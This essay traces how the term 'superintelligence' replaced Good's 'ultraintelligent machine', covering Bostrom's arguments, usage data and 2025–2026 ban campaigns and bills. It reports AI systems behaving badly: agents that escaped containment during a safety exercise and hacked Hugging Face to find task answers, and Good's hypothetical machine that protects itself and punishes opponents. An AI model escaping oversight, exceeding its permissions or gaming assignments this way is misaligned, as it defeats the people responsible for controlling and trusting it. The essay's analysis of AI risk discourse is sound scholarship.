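The word "superintelligence" may have drawn attention to the goals of such a system and the power it might gain, which are central subjects of AI risk research today. Although both terms can describe almost the same machine, "ultraintelligent machine" refers to a device that a company builds, owns and can presumably switch off. "Superintelligence" refers to a kind of mind, and people who hear of a powerful mind tend to ask what it wants.

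Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the book that made the word famous, is largely about these subjects. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review by Brundage (2015), highlights two claims from its chapter "The superintelligent will". The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a mind as able as Einstein's could in principle devote itself to counting blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would still want some of the same things, such as staying in existence, acquiring resources and becoming more intelligent. Together they imply that a superintelligence could be dangerous without being malicious. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI that, told to keep people "safe and happy", might seal them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

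The word "superintelligence" is also convenient. It fits on a book cover and in the name of a law, and it can mean either a being ("a superintelligence") or a level of ability ("a race to superintelligence"), while "ultraintelligent machine" can only mean the device. But Good also used the noun "ultraintelligence". In his remark about doubling the cost, which the filmmaker Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, he wrote that the machine "could exhibit ultraintelligence". Campaigners could have called for a ban on ultraintelligence just as easily, so convenience does little to explain why "superintelligence" caught on instead.

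### The rise after 2014

The usage figures look like better support. Nerlich found that in Google's collection of digitised books, "superintelligence" stays at the bottom of the graph until about 2014, the year of Bostrom's book, and then rises sharply. In the Nexis news database, she found a first increase around 2014 and an almost vertical one around 2022, which she thinks probably reflects ChatGPT's release. The blog post *Superintelligence, WTF* (2025) also reports a first real rise in 2014, but it uses the same Google book data, so it is not independent confirmation.

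These figures have flaws. A count of words in books probably includes titles in footnotes and bibliographies, so an author who merely cites *Superintelligence* may raise the count. Web searches are even harder to interpret. On Google Trends, searches peaked in 2020, when a film called *Superintelligence* came out, but Nerlich noticed that the related searches listed below the graph were almost all about Bostrom's book.

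The timing still points to the book as the cause. Journalists had applied the word to machines since 1977 and Bostrom had used it since 1997 with no visible effect on the curve, so the word alone evidently did not change much.

Bostrom's book had an unusually strong early reception for a work of philosophy. Brundage reported that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended it, and that Bostrom thought his ideas were gaining influence at major technology companies. Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, including $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom. Earlier work on long-term AI risk had mostly appeared in conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books, and Brundage judged Bostrom's book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive. He thought it demolished what Bostrom called the "null hypothesis", that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet.

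Many journalists misunderstood Bostrom's argument, according to Brundage. They tried to debunk Gates and Musk by describing how limited current AI was, but Bostrom had argued that the safety problem is hard enough to justify starting work on it decades early.

Better-informed critics attacked Bostrom's reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate mental skills, so there is no single place to improve it, and one project could hardly outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology progress much faster. This weakens Bostrom's argument that progress could speed up sharply once an AI adds its own effort to its developers'. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested that exponentially growing complexity might one day stop AI from improving, and that human intelligence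 may face the same limit. All three objections would apply equally if Bostrom had used Good's term, "ultraintelligent machine".

### Good's warnings

Good worried about the goals and power of such machines long before Bostrom. In 1959, six years before his paper on the ultraintelligent machine, he wrote that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he thought, would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings" (quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

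In a 1962 book chapter that Barrat quotes, Good predicted that intelligent machines would need to give political and economic advice to make up for the problems they caused. His examples were overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because they would design efficient robots.

Good went further in his 1970 paper, arguing that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine arriving soon was small, the consequences would be so enormous that people should already be considering them. He proposed his association for this reason, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

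In the same paper, the machine that picks its own operators has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians. His machine protects its own existence and gains political power, so the word "machine" did not stop him from considering these possibilities. Bostrom added a general argument that agents with many different goals would behave this way.

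Good also asked what would be lost if machines replaced people entirely. If the machines were not conscious, he wrote, there would be only a "zombie world", with a value of zero. He considered even this better than societies where most people live in misery and a few in luxury, because he gave those a negative value.

Other writers expressed similar worries in other words. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1966 an author named Cade described a dilemma for any government that built a machine with superhuman thinking ability. If the government restricted the machine's information, the machine would make worse decisions, but if it didn't, it would in effect surrender the country to the machine's judgment. Muehlhauser concluded that such ideas had developed gradually over many decades as they passed from one person to another.

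### The shortened quotation and Good's change of mind

Good's concern about danger is easy to miss because of how people quote him. Barrat notes that they almost always leave out the 1965 paper's opening line, about the survival of man, and the condition that the machine be docile. A reader who knows only the shortened version could easily conclude that Good described the intelligence explosion and later writers discovered the danger. Barrat himself had grouped Good with optimists such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The new word did not cause this misunderstanding, since Vinge in 1993 and Bostrom in 2014 both quoted the passage with its condition.

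Barrat revised his view after visiting Virginia Tech, where Good had worked since 1967. Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a short autobiography that Good had written in 1998, when he received a Computer Pioneer Award. Nobody had read it out at the ceremony. In it, Good quoted the 1965 paper's opening line and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

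This account rests on one document, and Barrat, who made it public, was writing a book about the dangers of AI. But he quotes it directly, and the wording is hard to read as hopeful. Good wrote it in the year Bostrom's paper appeared, still using his own term, and gave competition between countries as the reason for his pessimism. The word "superintelligence" does not seem to have influenced his change of view.

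### Why the word's effect is hard to isolate

Good's warnings did not create a field of research, whereas similar warnings attracted money and public attention after 2014. The new word is only one of the differences. Good had written scattered passages, while Bostrom wrote a book-length argument, and famous people recommended his book. ChatGPT then let the public try a capable AI. A graph of the word's frequency combines all these influences, so it cannot show whether people would have worried less if Bostrom had kept Good's term.

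Bengio's change of position suggests that the word did little to persuade people. In 2015 he knew the term and doubted the idea. Ten years later he was among the first to sign a call for a ban on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the campaign's press release, quotes him as saying that AI could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within a few years. The word was the same both times, so it cannot explain the change, and progress in AI is a much more likely cause.

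Recent incidents also affect the discussion of AI risk. When US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026, he referred to an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment.

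The claim that "superintelligence" turns people's attention to a mind and its goals is an interpretation, and some usage fits it. Hardin quotes the actor Stephen Fry, who said that superintelligence would "by definition" result in a power that people could neither understand nor control. Neither Bostrom's definition nor the campaign's mentions control, so Fry added an idea that the word suggested to him. However, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, warns of "machines humans cannot control", which shows that "machines" can sound alarming too.

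Some related evidence concerns the term "AI". Maas's literature review, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, cites a study by Krafft and colleagues, who found that policymakers tend to define AI by its likeness to human performance, while researchers tend to define it by its technical functions. They suggested that the policymakers' definitions might steer policy towards future threats. But people already worried about future threats may also be more likely to choose those definitions. A survey could test the claim about "superintelligence" more directly by describing the same system to two groups under different names and asking each group what worried them.

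### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

The word's effect is easier to see where a definition determines what people may build. On 22 October 2025, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, including Bengio's. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) loosely explained the term as AI "vastly more capable than humans". The statement is more exact, referring to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

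The statement's definition of superintelligence keeps Bostrom's sense, but its wording is closer to that of Good, whose machine had to far surpass any person in all intellectual activities. The signatories want development prohibited until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. This resembles Good's condition that the machine tell us how to keep it under control.

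Hardin's press release uses a weaker definition, outperforming all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, and does not specify a margin. A system slightly better than everyone at 60 percent of tasks would meet this definition but not the statement's.

Members of Congress have moved further from Bostrom's definition. LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes a Senate bill of September 2025 that would require developers to take part in federal risk testing. According to CongressDocket, the bill's definition of artificial superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman cognitive performance. Bostrom's definition does not require autonomous operation, so a system that only answered questions could satisfy it.

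A year later, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the planned bill, proposed a much weaker test. A system would count if it could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. But most writers call a system that merely matches people AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that superintelligence generally means something beyond that.

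The sponsors seem to have dropped the word "match" before they introduced the bill on 23 September. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes one that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Under either description, a system only slightly better than people would qualify, and "human" might mean an ordinary person instead of the best experts.

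The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Maas calls such definitions risk-based because they specify a dangerous capability. An AI that excelled at biology and cyberattacks but was mediocre at most other things might qualify, although it would not be superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

Outside law and campaigns, people often use the word without defining it. Nerlich quotes a 2024 blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which said that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Nerlich also quotes a description, attributed to IBM, of an "inexhaustible, hyper-intelligent super-being". When Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in 2025 that superintelligence was close, The Free Press ran a symposium with the question "What Is It?" in its headline. One commentator, quoted in *Superintelligence,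 WTF*, took the announcement as a sign that Meta had fallen behind its competitors. Meta's phrase "personal superintelligence" specifies only whom the system would serve, leaving open how capable it would have to be.

President Donald Trump has used the word most broadly. Roll Call reported that in September 2026 he said he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

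| Use | Comparison class | Does it keep Bostrom's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, September 2025 | Humans, not specified further | Partly; it adds autonomy |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | All humans | Yes |
| Press release by Hardin | All humans | Partly; "most" tasks, by any margin |
| Meta, "personal superintelligence" | None in the phrase | Unclear |
| Summary by Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Humans, not specified further | No; matching them is enough |
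| Sanders and Casar's bill as introduced | Humans, or none for the test of destructive ability | Partly; any margin is enough |
| Trump, September 2026 | None | No; it means AI in general |

### What the bill would ban

The bill's list of six "precursor" traits may matter more to today's developers than its definition of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call reports that others include the ability to deceive humans and the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

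Reason argues that the bill would therefore outlaw the leading models already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' statement in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites the evaluation group METR, which estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was being used in research.

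The sponsors could reply that automating research means doing all of it, which current models cannot do, but their press release makes that reply awkward. Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI does not answer Reason's criticism either, because that criticism is about the most advanced models.

Maas calls this kind of problem "governance misspecification". Lawmakers choose a category to stand in for the harm they want to prevent, and the category turns out to be wrong or becomes outdated. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a high-performance computer as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. The Sanders and Casar bill carries a similar risk because it would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a figure that does not directly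 measure what a system can do.

Reason's criticism centres on essentially the same trait that Good's argument starts from, the ability to design better machines. In November 2026 Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought it might win some Republican support. Such a law could target the intelligence explosion without having to define superintelligence.
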